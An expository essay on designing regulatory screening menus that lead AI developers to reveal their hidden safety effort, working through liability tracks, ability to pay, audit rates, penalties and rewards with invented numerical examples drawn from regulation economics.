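# Screening menus that make AI developers reveal their safety effort

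## Hidden safety effort and the idea of a menu

A screening menu is a set of options that a regulator offers on the same terms to every firm in an industry. Each option pairs obligations with a reward. The regulator designs the options so that different kinds of firms will want different ones, then learns something about each firm from its choice. Economists worked out most of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, with insurance customers and public utilities in mind. It may also help a government that wants AI developers to work hard on safety but has trouble finding out which of them do.

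Safety effort means the costly work a developer does to make its AI systems safe, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, fixing the problems those tests find, guarding the model against theft, and delaying a launch while staff investigate a problem. Most of this work happens inside the company, so outsiders see only signs of it, and a developer can produce many of the same signs without doing the work. A deep audit, meaning an inspection with access to the developer's internal records, staff and systems, would show far more, but it is expensive, and no regulator could run one on every developer all the time.

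### What outsiders can see

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers from the outside. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven independent experts gave the grades. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell whether a developer that discloses little about safety also does little. It cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true.

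Spending is hard to use as a measure of safety effort because companies seldom publish the relevant figures. The institute could not assess, for example, how much they invest in protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Published sums can also be hard to interpret. When the institute asked developers whether they had a plan for keeping highly capable AI controllable, OpenAI's answer included a $25 billion commitment by its foundation. That sum covers curing disease as well as "AI resilience", and it doesn't show what OpenAI spends on making its own models safe. Even an honestly reported safety budget would depend on what the company counts as safety work, since training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests also makes it easier to sell. The budget would also not show whether the work was any good.

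*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counted publications instead. A language model sorted the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by topic. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, which does not fit either lab's reputation. Readers soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its safety work. One added that the labs publish little of their work on frontier models, so the share that matters cannot be worked out from public data. Finke had conceded at the outset that the link between the count and what it was meant to measure was dubious.

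Written policies have a different weakness, because developers report on their own compliance. In the institute's survey, Google DeepMind described its safety framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". The expert panel nonetheless graded OpenAI's framework above Google DeepMind's and Meta's. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI does less of what it promised, promised more, or answered more candidly. Developers can also change their policies after getting credit for them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain danger lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary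 system is eroding before governments have anything durable to replace it. Makers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often publish less about safety to begin with. A survey of thirty agents, described in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, found plenty of published material on what the agents can do but little evidence about safety practices.

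The remaining evidence is test scores, which someone other than the developer can produce, but they measure the product and are only indirect evidence of the work behind it. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, point out that any test uses a finite sample of questions, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. They also show that a developer could game some rules by switching at random between two models that each break the rule. The mixture passes although neither model has improved. A developer can also score well while showing outsiders very little of its safety process. The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with better benchmark results than they had expected, although the company had published no safety framework and got an F for risk assessment. Its engineers may have done careful work that nobody outside has seen, or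 the benchmarks may be easy to do well on.

### What a developer is and what it does

The regulator does not know how skilled the developer's safety staff are, how easily safeguards can be added to its systems, or how much a delayed launch would hurt it. Economists call such facts the developer's hidden type, which the developer knows before it makes any choices. The regulator also does not know what the developer does from day to day, which is called its hidden action. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, treat these as separate problems, calling the first adverse selection and the second moral hazard. Their firms are utilities, which know their own costs better than the regulator does (type) and whose managers may or may not be working hard to reduce those costs (action). The economist Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, sees the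 same difficulty with AI developers.

A small invented example helps distinguish the two. It has two developers, and the regulator cannot tell which is which. All sums are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Diligent developer | Lax developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the safety effort | 20 | 60 |
| Cost of meeting the standard track | 40 | 40 |
| Yearly chance of a serious harm, with effort | 1% | 1% |
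| Yearly chance of a serious harm, without effort | 5% | 5% |
| Size of the harm if it happens | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The standard track is a list of fixed obligations that an official can check from outside, without a deep audit. "Diligent" and "lax" describe a developer's cost of safety effort and carry no moral judgment. The lax developer may have built its products in a way that makes safeguards expensive to add. A developer's type is this cost, which is 20 for the diligent developer and 60 for the lax one. Its action is whether it makes the effort in a given year. Either developer can choose not to, so the diligent one could also save the 20 and do nothing.

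Effort lowers the expected harm from 60 (5% of 1,200) to 12 (1% of 1,200), a gain of 48. On these numbers, the regulator wants effort from the diligent developer, whose effort costs 20, but would lose by forcing it from the lax one, whose effort costs 60. The regulator also considers how much harm the standard track prevents when deciding whether the obligations are worth having. That amount doesn't affect which track a developer prefers, as long as the harm falls on other people.

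A regulator that waits to see who causes harm will learn slowly which developers make an effort. Suppose it starts out thinking effort and no effort are equally likely. After a year without harm, it should put the probability of effort at about 51%, since 99% of years with effort pass without harm and so do 95% of years without effort. Ten years without harm raise the probability only to about 60%. A harm is much stronger evidence, moving the regulator from even odds to five to one that there was no effort, but by then the 1,200 has been lost.

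### Screening, signalling and auditing

An insurer selling accident cover does not know which customers are accident-prone, but the customers have a better idea. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) explains the solution that Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed in 1976. The insurer offers full cover at a high premium and a cheaper policy with a deductible, the part of any loss that customers pay themselves. Customers who expect few accidents do not much mind the deductible and choose the cheaper policy, while those who expect many pay the higher premium to avoid it. Their choices reveal which of them are high-risk without anyone having to disclose it.

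This is called screening, where the side that lacks the information writes the options and the informed side chooses. If different types choose different options, the outcome is called separation, and the choice reveals the type. If all types choose the same option, the outcome is called pooling, and the regulator or insurer learns nothing. The deductible has to be just large enough to deter high-risk customers, because anything beyond that leaves careful customers with less cover for no purpose.

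In signalling, the informed side moves first, without being offered a menu. Michael Spence's example, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also sets out, is education. Suppose a degree adds nothing to a worker's productivity but is easier for able people to get. Able workers may then study only to show their ability, and employers may be right to pay graduates more. This can work only if the signal is sufficiently harder for some types to get than for others. A badge that every developer can buy at the same price doesn't distinguish between them. The same model allows a pooling outcome, in which employers ignore degrees and pay everyone the average wage, so nobody has a reason to study.

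An audit checks the facts directly. A regulator can audit developers at random, without a menu, but it can also use a firm's own choice to decide when to audit. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), a utility reports its expected costs, which affect the price it may charge. The regulator audits when the report is high, and orders a refund if the true costs are lower than the report implied. A firm with low costs then has less to gain by exaggerating them. For AI, it is more natural to concentrate audits on developers that have asked for lighter treatment, since they are the ones that could gain from falsely claiming effort.

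### Two conditions every menu has to meet

The menu has a standard track, S, and an audited track, A. On track A, a developer promises safety effort, takes on lighter obligations and accepts some chance of a deep audit. D(A) is the diligent developer's total yearly cost on track A, including expected penalties and minus rewards, and L(A) is the same total for the lax developer. D(S) and L(S) are the corresponding totals for track S.

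The participation constraint requires that each type find at least one option acceptable. A public utility can turn down a contract, and an AI developer can keep its product out of a country or move elsewhere. If a menu drives away the developers it was meant for, the regulator learns nothing from it. The example assumes that both developers are willing to pay 40 and stay in business, so the standard track satisfies the constraint for both. Such a menu is more lenient than the scheme of Singh and colleagues, because it gives the lax developer an option of its own, while they want developers that fall short of the requirement to stay out of the market.

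The incentive constraint is that no type prefers the option meant for another. With the audited track meant for the diligent developer, that gives two inequalities:

- D(A) ≤ D(S): the diligent developer does at least as well on the audited track.
- L(S) ≤ L(A): the lax developer does at least as well on the standard track.

In practice the regulator wants a margin in both inequalities, since an indifferent developer could choose either option. Together, the inequalities imply that moving from S to A must raise the lax developer's costs by more than the diligent developer's, or lower them by less. If the move changes both developers' costs by the same amount, no reward will attract one without attracting the other. The audited track therefore has to include something that costs the lax developer more. Safety effort meets this requirement, costing the lax developer 60 and the diligent one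 20, provided they actually have to make the effort.

### Where the idea comes from

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked how to regulate a monopoly when only the monopoly knows its costs. They let the price and subsidy depend on the costs the firm reported, and looked for the best scheme in which the firm never makes a loss (the participation constraint) and never gains by misreporting (the incentive constraint). The firm in their model could not change its costs. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, added hidden effort. Managers can lower costs by working harder, and the regulator sees the final cost but can't tell how much of it is due to effort and how much to technology. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Jean Tirole* (2014), its background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, describes the best scheme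 as a menu of contracts. The most efficient firm takes a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, so it works as hard as it should. Less efficient firms take contracts under which the regulator refunds part of their costs, and they work less hard. The efficient firm also earns more profit than it needs to stay in business, which economists call an information rent. It could have posed as an inefficient firm, so the regulator has to make honest reporting at least as profitable.

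A simple menu can still be useful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a result by William Rogerson that two contracts, one with a fixed price and one with full reimbursement, can capture at least three quarters of the benefit of the best possible menu. The proof relies on particular assumptions about how effort costs rise and how types are distributed, so the fraction can't be assumed to hold for AI. The result is still some reason to start with two tracks.

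Laffont and Tirole's regulator sees a cost figure that reflects how hard the firm works. This feature of the utility models is harder to carry over because safety effort has no such yearly figure, only a harm that is rare even when nobody makes an effort. Suppose the regulator offers to waive the standard track's 40 for any developer that promises safety effort. If promises were binding, the diligent developer would accept, paying 20 instead of 40, and the lax one would decline, since effort would cost it 60. But if nobody checks, either developer can promise, do nothing and pay nothing. Both then accept, so the result is pooling, and neither makes any safety effort. A deep audit of every developer every year could catch the empty promises, but the menu was supposed to avoid that expense. The question is whether any menu can separate the two developers when the regulator can afford to audit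 them only some of the time.

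## Writing two options and checking who would choose which

Making developers pay for the harm they cause can replace frequent audits, because a developer that works on safety expects to cause less harm. Whether this leads the two developers in the example to choose different tracks depends on what each would pay on each track. Calculating those amounts is the first step in designing any menu.

### The difference has to run the right way

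Call the option meant for the lax developer X and the one meant for the diligent developer Y. D and L stand, as before, for what an option costs each of them in a year. The menu can separate them only if

D(Y) − D(X) < L(Y) − L(X).

Economists call this the single-crossing condition. It follows from the two incentive constraints: moving from X to Y must add less to the diligent developer's costs than to the lax one's. If the condition holds, some reward for choosing Y (or some fee, if Y is already too attractive) will lead the diligent developer to choose Y and the lax one to choose X.

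A menu can easily attract the wrong developer. Suppose X costs either developer 40, while Y costs the diligent one 32 and the lax one 60. The diligent developer saves 8 by choosing Y and the lax one would lose 20, so they separate without any reward. Now suppose the diligent developer's staff have already written most of the documents that X requires, so X costs it only 15. Switching to Y then costs it 17, against 20 for the lax developer, so the regulator has to set a reward for Y between 17 and 20. If X costs the diligent developer only 10, switching costs it 22. A reward of 21 would then attract only the lax developer, and no flat reward would attract only the diligent one. A company that is good at safety may well be good at paperwork too, so the regulator needs to estimate what both options cost each type of developer.

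Dean (2017), in the lecture notes *Adverse Selection*, states the single-crossing condition for any number of types: each further unit of whatever the menu requires must be worth more to a higher type than to a lower one, at every level. This is written ∂²U/∂q∂θ > 0, where U is the firm's payoff, q the amount required and θ the type. The condition gets its name from a graph of the combinations of amount and payment that each type finds equally good, on which the curves of two different types cross only once. When the condition holds, a regulator can find payments to support any schedule that requires at least as much of a higher type as of a lower one. The regulator also needs to compare only neighbouring options, because if no type prefers the options just above and below its own, no type prefers a more distant one either. With safety effort, the condition would fail if one developer found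 basic testing cheaper than its rival did but deeper investigation more expensive.

The check has to cover everything a developer could do on each track, including combinations of actions that the regulator considered only one at a time. Singh and colleagues describe a rule-breaking developer that switches at random between two models. They prove that a regulator that sees only test evidence can keep every compliant developer in the market and every non-compliant one out if and only if the non-compliant results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing models has to count as failing too.

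Checklists usually break this condition, even when each item would be enforceable alone. Suppose a rule requires 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% and 70%, another scores 70% and 95%, and both fail. A developer that randomly picks one of the two models to answer each query averages 82.5% for both groups and passes. The regulator can treat such mixtures as failures, but then it also rejects some developers that meet the rule honestly. This matters for the standard track, which is a checklist of fixed obligations.

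### The profit left to the better type

Even a menu that meets the condition has to leave the better type an information rent. Baron and Myerson calculated this rent for a monopoly with hidden costs, and Armstrong and Sappington give a version with two types.

Suppose a utility's cost is either $4 or $6 a unit, with equal probability, and only the utility knows which. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 20 − p units. There are no fixed costs. A regulator that knew the cost would set the price equal to it and leave the utility no profit. If the regulator offers both prices and lets the utility choose, a utility with a cost of $4 will choose the $6 price, sell 14 units and make $2 on each. To get it to choose the lower price, the regulator has to pay it at least $28. In general, the low-cost utility's profit must be at least the cost gap multiplied by the quantity sold under the high-cost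 option.

The regulator can reduce this payment by making the high-cost option worse. If it raises that option's price to $8 and takes back the high-cost firm's extra profit as a fee, customers buy only 12 units, and the low-cost firm needs only $24 to be honest. This saves $4 when the firm's cost is low. When the cost is high, it loses $2 worth of purchases that customers would have valued above cost. With even odds that is a good trade, and $8 is the best price for a regulator that puts no weight on the firm's profit. The general formula is

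price of the high-cost option = high cost + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × cost gap,

where φ is the probability that the firm has low costs and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the regulator gives to a dollar of the firm's profit. The more likely the better type is, the more the regulator spoils the other type's option. The low-cost option keeps its efficient price, because the high-cost firm has no wish to choose it. A regulator that values the firm's profit as highly as customers' money (α = 1) doesn't spoil anything and simply lets the better type keep the larger sum.

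The AI example contains the same trade-off. Suppose the first 25 units of obligations on the standard track do nearly all the good and the remaining 15 do very little. A regulator that knew a developer was lax would stop at 25. But if the other track costs the diligent developer 32, a standard track at 25 would attract both developers. To separate them, the regulator can offer the diligent developer a reward of more than 7 or keep at least 7 units of nearly useless obligations on the standard track. The reward is better when most developers are lax, and the extra obligations are better when most are diligent. The extra obligations also make the menu politically fragile, because they seem wasteful to someone who looks only at the standard track, and removing them may lead both developers to choose that track.

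Armstrong and Sappington describe a case in which the regulator avoids the trade-off. If firms with low running costs have high fixed costs, a firm that exaggerates its running costs must understate its fixed costs. When firms differ by similar amounts in both, a firm gains nothing by lying in either direction, and the regulator can leave it no profit. The nearest equivalent among AI developers might be a small laboratory with strong safety researchers and no compliance department. It would find safety effort easy and the standard track burdensome, so it would need little reward to leave that track.

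### Fryer's case against a single rule

Fryer argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026 that governments should offer AI companies such menus. He objected to existing laws that place the same duties on firms regardless of their hidden costs and motives. His examples were an Illinois law against AI hiring decisions with discriminatory outcomes; New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced systems to report safety incidents within 72 hours; and the EU AI Act, which has penalties of up to 7% of global revenue. He says that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than human judgment alone did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it.

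In the running example, no single rule suits both developers. If the regulator puts both on the standard track, the diligent one spends 40 and has no reason to make the effort. The total cost to society would be 40 even if the standard track prevented all harm, compared with 32 if the diligent developer made the effort without the standard track (20 for the effort plus 12 in remaining expected harm). Forcing effort on both developers would also be a mistake, because the lax one's effort costs more than the harm it prevents.

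The hiring story is weaker evidence. Fryer doesn't name the companies or say how many there are, and he complains that the Illinois law defines AI so broadly that it might cover nearly any recommendation system. A menu with the same definition would frighten the same companies, while a uniform law with a narrower definition might not. Uniform duties, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours, can also give the regulator information about a developer, although an incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

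### Strict liability for the safe developer

Fryer describes two menus. In the first, a safe firm accepts strict liability, meaning it pays for any harm it causes even if it was not at fault, and a risky firm accepts oversight. In the example, these options are the liability track and the standard track.

On the liability track, the diligent developer would make the effort, because it would spend 20 and expect to pay 12 for harm, a total of 32, compared with an expected 60 without effort. The lax developer would make no effort, because effort would raise its expected total from 60 to 72. If the standard track costs 40, the diligent developer chooses liability and the lax one chooses the standard track. Any standard track costing between 32 and 60 would give the same result, without the need for an audit.

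This result is attractive because the regulator doesn't need to know what good safety work looks like. The developer bears the whole cost of the harm, so it has a reason to use whatever it knows about its own systems to reduce that harm. Armstrong and Sappington similarly point out that a utility that receives the full value its customers get from the product uses its better information in the public interest.

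The menu works less well for developers between the diligent and lax ones. A third developer, whose effort costs 40, would pay 52 on the liability track, so it would choose the standard track even though its effort is worth 48 to society. The regulator could add a reward of 15 to the liability track. The third developer would then join and pay 37, while the lax one would still stay away because it would have to pay 45. But the diligent developer would also get the reward, which would raise its saving compared with the standard track from 8 to 23. Each additional type the regulator wants to attract increases the profit left to the most diligent developer.

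How much a regulator loses by offering only two tracks depends on how varied the developers are. *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, by Chu and Sappington, tests how far Rogerson's three-quarters result for a fixed price and full reimbursement holds. When suppliers' costs vary widely and high costs are likely, the share can fall below 20%. Replacing the fixed price with a contract that reimburses a fraction of costs raised the share to more than 80% in the same case, and kept it at 73% or higher in the family of cases analysed. The percentages do not carry over to safety, but they suggest that a track on which the firm bears all the costs may attract only the very best firms.

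### Developers that cannot pay

So far, both developers could pay 1,200. Suppose now that neither can pay more than 400, because a larger claim would bankrupt it.

| Yearly cost | Diligent developer | Lax developer |
|---|---|---|
| Liability track, can pay 1,200, with effort | 32 | 72 |
| Liability track, can pay 1,200, without effort | 60 | 60 |
| Liability track, can pay 400, with effort | 24 | 64 |
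| Liability track, can pay 400, without effort | 20 | 20 |
| Standard track | 40 | 40 |

Effort still prevents 48 of expected harm, but it now saves the developer only 16 (4% of 400), less than the 20 it costs the diligent developer. Neither developer makes the effort, and both expect to pay 20. Both therefore choose liability if the standard track costs more than 20 and the standard track if it costs less, so no price separates them.

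*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation for accidents in general. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Under strict liability, people with few enough assets take no care, and above that point their care rises with what they have to lose. In the example, the diligent developer makes the effort only if it can lose more than 500, since 4% of 500 is 20. The lax developer prefers a standard track at 40 only if it can lose more than 800, since 5% of 800 is 40. Between those two amounts, the regulator can still separate the developers by making the standard track cheaper. If both can pay 600, for example, the standard track has to cost between 26 and 30.

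Developers also differ in wealth. If the diligent developer can pay 1,200 and the lax one only 400, the liability track costs them 32 and 20. A standard track costing 40 would attract neither. One costing 25 would attract the diligent developer and leave the lax one on the liability track, the opposite of what the regulator wanted. The regulator can avoid this by admitting to the liability track only developers that can show they could pay, since ability to pay is much easier to check than safety effort.

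Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a party pays only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, the diligent developer with 450 to lose would skip the effort, because skipping it costs 22.5 and making it costs 24.5. Under negligence, the developer would make the effort, which costs 20 and removes the liability. But a court then has to find out whether the developer made the effort, so the deep audit is needed again, this time after the harm.

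Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims get their money, but it would restore the separation only if the insurer can observe effort. The insurer would then charge a premium of 12 to a developer that makes the effort and 60 to one that doesn't, and the choices would be the same as with full liability. An insurer that can't observe effort has to charge both developers the same. With full cover, neither would make the effort, so the premium would be 60 and both would choose the standard track. Shavell notes more generally that insurance can weaken the motive to take care when the insurer can't monitor it. Leaving part of the loss with the developer doesn't help here, because the diligent developer needs more than 500 at stake and has only 400.

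The companies building the most advanced AI vary greatly in their ability to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups plausibly could not, since much of their value lies in software, reputation and staff who can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors, unless the disaster scared them off. These judgments rest on figures from mid-2025, and both companies are now several times larger. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, leaving the economy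 largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

A developer that can pay $20 billion may still have too little to lose if the harm is larger and rarer. If the harm in the example is a hundred times larger ($120 billion) and a hundred times rarer (0.01% a year with effort, 0.05% without), effort still prevents $48 million of expected harm a year and costs $20 million. But the diligent developer now makes the effort only if it has more than $50 billion to lose. With $20 billion at stake, effort would save it just $8 million a year. Strict liability therefore works best for fairly frequent harms of moderate size, which are also the harms a regulator can learn about most quickly by waiting.

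Trout earlier argued that ability to pay was the main problem but now doubts it. The standard model counts only a company's current assets and ignores future profits and everything else its owners would lose in a bankruptcy, so it may understate how much a startup fears a disaster. Trout also thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and falling behind is a more immediate threat to a startup than a rare accident. If that is right, even a rich developer may give expected liability less weight than the table does, and the liability track will attract developers that don't intend to make the effort.

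### An audit for the safe developer

Fryer's second menu reverses the roles. Option A offers lighter rules to a firm that lets an auditor inspect it. Option B lets a firm keep its secrets but makes it strictly liable. The safe firm should choose A because it has nothing to hide, and the risky firm should choose B because an audit would reveal that it is risky.

Suppose the lighter rules of Option A cost either developer 10, and both can again pay 1,200. Option B then costs the diligent developer 32 and the lax one 60, as on the liability track. Strict liability kept the lax developer off the diligent developer's track in the first menu, but here it is part of the option meant for the lax developer, who can avoid it by choosing A. The lax developer will do so unless the audit's expected cost to it is more than 50. Option A would cost the diligent developer 30 for the rules and the effort,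 which is 2 less than B, provided the audit hardly ever fails it by mistake.

An auditor's visit doesn't cost 50 by itself. The cost has to come from what happens after a bad finding, and Fryer's proposal is that firms on this track face no penalties unless harm is documented. If there is no penalty at all, both developers choose A, pay 10 and make no effort. Making the penalty for documented harm very large doesn't solve the problem either:

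- Below 440, both developers choose A and neither makes the effort.
- Between 440 and 1,000, the diligent developer chooses B and makes the effort, while the lax one chooses A and doesn't.
- Above 1,000, both choose B.

A penalty that depends on harm works just like liability, so it attracts and repels the same developers as liability does. In the middle range the two developers do choose different options, but the lax one chooses Option A, so a regulator that took Option A as a sign of safety would trust the wrong developer. The regulator has to penalize a developer when the auditor finds that it made no effort, whether or not anyone has been hurt. One such penalty would be to move a developer that fails the audit to Option B for the year, but this would deter the lax developer only if the audit caught it more than five times in six.

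Formal work on combining menus with liability supports the same conclusion. *On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2004) studies a firm that privately knows how much damage it could cause. The regulator sets a standard of precaution beforehand, and a court may discover the extent of the damage after an accident. A menu of rewards, penalties and standards can then achieve the best outcome for society if the regulator can verify the firm's precautions. If the regulator can't, no menu can eliminate all of the loss from hidden effort.

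The cost of Option B also depends on the developers' wealth. If neither can pay more than 400, B costs each of them 20. Option A would cost the diligent developer 30, so even with a perfect audit, both would choose B and make no effort unless the regulator added a reward of more than 10 to A.

The regulator can avoid this by using the standard track in place of Option B. The diligent developer then chooses between 30 on the audited track and 40 on the standard track, which raises its margin from 2 to 10, so the audit must cost it less than 10 a year on average. The lax developer chooses between 10 plus the expected cost of the audit and 40, so the audit must cost it more than 30 a year on average, down from 50 with Option B.

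## Setting the audit rate, the penalty and the reward

A regulator can decide how often to audit, how much a developer loses by failing, and how large a reward to offer for joining the audited track. It cannot directly set what audits cost each developer on average, because that depends on these decisions and on how accurate the audits are.

### The condition for separation

The reward, R, is what a developer gains by moving from the standard track to the audited one, before subtracting the cost of effort and any penalties. The standard track costs 40 and the audited track's lighter obligations cost 10, so R is 30. The regulator can raise R by adding money or legal protection, or lower it by keeping more obligations. The probability of a deep audit in a given year is q, and F is the total loss from failing one, including any part of the reward the developer has to give back.

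An audit can wrongly pass a developer or wrongly fail one. Let d be the chance that an audit fails a developer that made no effort, and a the chance that it fails one that made an effort. The example uses d = 0.8 and a = 0.05, which are invented, like its other numbers.

| Average yearly gain, compared with the standard track | Diligent developer | Lax developer |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the audited track and makes the effort | R − 20 − qaF | R − 60 − qaF |
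| Joins the audited track and makes no effort | R − qdF | R − qdF |

Without effort, the two developers expect the same result, because the audit responds to what a developer did and not to what effort would have cost it. The menu separates them if three things hold:

- R ≥ 20 + qaF, so the diligent developer gains by joining and working.
- R ≤ qdF, so the lax developer gains nothing by joining and doing no work.
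- R ≤ 60 + qaF, so the lax developer gains nothing by joining and working.

The limit R ≤ qdF also keeps the diligent developer working after it joins, because if it stopped, it would be no better off than on the standard track.

With R at 30, the lax developer stays away if 0.8 × qF is at least 30, so qF must be at least 37.5. If failing costs 200, the regulator must audit each developer on the track with a probability of 18.75% a year. If failing costs 50, the probability rises to 75%. If it costs less than 37.5, even an audit every year won't keep the lax developer out. There is also an upper limit on qF, because wrongful failures cost the diligent developer 5% of it. Once qF passes 200, that loss exceeds the 10 the diligent developer would otherwise gain, and it goes back to the standard track.

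Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, find the same relationship for people who misstate facts about themselves to get a benefit. With perfect audits, the audit rate that removes the profit from lying is the gain from the lie divided by the penalty. Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Auctions*, study sales of advertising space in which the auctioneer audits bidders at random and penalizes those whose advertisements harm other people. In their model, the most harmful bidders stop bidding, so the threat of an audit can work without catching anyone. An auctioneer that audits one bidder in five charges five times the average penalty it wants to impose.

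For a developer that cares only about its expected loss, a 75% chance of losing 50 deters as well as an 18.75% chance of losing 200. Real developers may not think this way. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models under different audit rules and found that frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, even when the expected fine was the same.

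An audit's accuracy matters as much as its frequency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. This auditor finds any particular fault in only 32% of audits. If d were 0.32 instead of 0.8, the regulator would need an audit rate of 47% at F = 200. Over three yearly audits, the auditor has a 69% chance of finding the fault, but a developer on the audited track would also collect the reward three times, so repeating the audit doesn't relax the condition.

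### How large the reward should be

A larger reward makes the menu harder to enforce because it also attracts the lax developer. The table gives the lowest audit rate that deters the lax developer from trying to claim the reward.

| Reward R | F = 50 | F = 100 | F = 200 | F = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3 | 53.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 75% | 37.5% | 18.75% | 9.4% |
| 60 | impossible | 75% | 37.5% | 18.75% |

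Doubling the reward from 30 to 60 doubles the audit rate. A regulator that raises the reward to attract more developers to the audited track therefore has more developers to audit and needs more auditors for each one.

The smallest reward that works is the one at which both developers are indifferent. Setting 20 + 0.05 × qF equal to 0.8 × qF gives qF = 26.7 and R = 21.3. With F at 200, the audit rate is 13.3%. More generally, if c is the highest effort cost of any developer the regulator wants on the track, the cheapest menu has

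qF = c / (d − a) and R = cd / (d − a).

A regulator would be unwise to set the reward as low as R = 21.3, because the diligent developer would gain nothing by joining and would stay on the standard track if its effort turned out to cost 22 instead of 20. At R = 30 and q = 18.75%, it gains about 8 a year, which is its information rent, and any developer whose effort costs up to about 28 would join. The developer from the liability example whose effort costs 40 would need a reward of 42.7 and an audit rate of 26.7%. Waiving the whole standard track would be worth only 40 to that developer, so the regulator would have to offer something more.

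Under a uniform rule, the regulator would instead order both developers to make the effort and audit both. With F at 200, the lax developer obeys only if the audit rate q is at least 40%, because effort costs it 60 and reduces its expected penalty by 150 × q. The regulator then carries out an average of 0.8 deep audits a year for the pair, compared with 0.19 under the menu with R = 30. It also makes the lax developer spend 60 to prevent 48 of harm. Wrongful failures raise the lax developer's cost to 64 a year, and it may prefer to leave. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a similar danger in a model of one AI provider and the businesses that use its system. Minimum safety levels raise investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

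A uniform rule with an audit rate of 13.3% would get effort only from the diligent developer, as the cheapest menu does. But it would need twice as many audits, because the lax developer would also be subject to them. The lax developer would pay about 21 a year in expected penalties without changing its behavior, and the regulator would learn that it was lax only by catching it.

The regulator can also get both developers to pool on the audited track and make an effort there. This takes a reward of at least 64 and, with F at 200, an audit rate of at least 40%. Whether this is better than separation depends on how much harm the effort prevents. In the running example, separation is better if the standard track prevents at least 40 of the 60 in expected harm, as it must to be worth its own cost. A lax developer then costs society at most 60 on the standard track, compared with 82 when working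 on the audited track (10 for the lighter obligations, 60 for effort and 12 in remaining harm).

Suppose a serious harm would cost 3,000 instead of 1,200. Effort then prevents 120 of expected harm. A lax developer costs society 100 if it makes a high effort on the audited track, and 190 minus the harm that the obligations prevent if it takes the standard track. Pooling on high effort is now better unless the standard track prevents more than 90 of the 150 in expected harm. A regulator that expects very large harms should care less about sorting developers and more about getting all of them to make a high effort, provided it can afford the audits.

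### Why losing the reward is not enough

A penalty that only takes back the reward after a failed audit is not enough to keep the lax developer out. If F equals R, the lax developer loses the reward with probability qd and keeps it otherwise, so joining gains it R × (1 − qd) on average. That gain is positive unless the regulator audits every year and the audit never misses.

For example, if the audit rate q is 25% and the reward R is 30, the regulator catches a developer that makes no effort one year in five. The total penalty F then has to be 150. Losing the reward accounts for 30 of that, so the fine has to be 120. Even with an audit every year, the fine would have to be 7.5.

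Expelling a developer from the audited track for good doesn't keep the lax developer away either. It would have been on the standard track anyway, so expulsion just returns it there, and it keeps the rewards from any years in which it wasn't caught. The threat of expulsion can help to keep the diligent developer working, because that developer would lose the profit it makes on the audited track every year.

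The regulator may also be unable to take the reward back. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that when a scheme grants a benefit and audits afterwards, the recipient has already enjoyed the benefit, which limits the punishment. A developer that spent a year under lighter obligations may have released a product months earlier than it otherwise could have, and the regulator can't undo the release. If the regulator can't recover the value in money, the fine in the example has to be the full 150.

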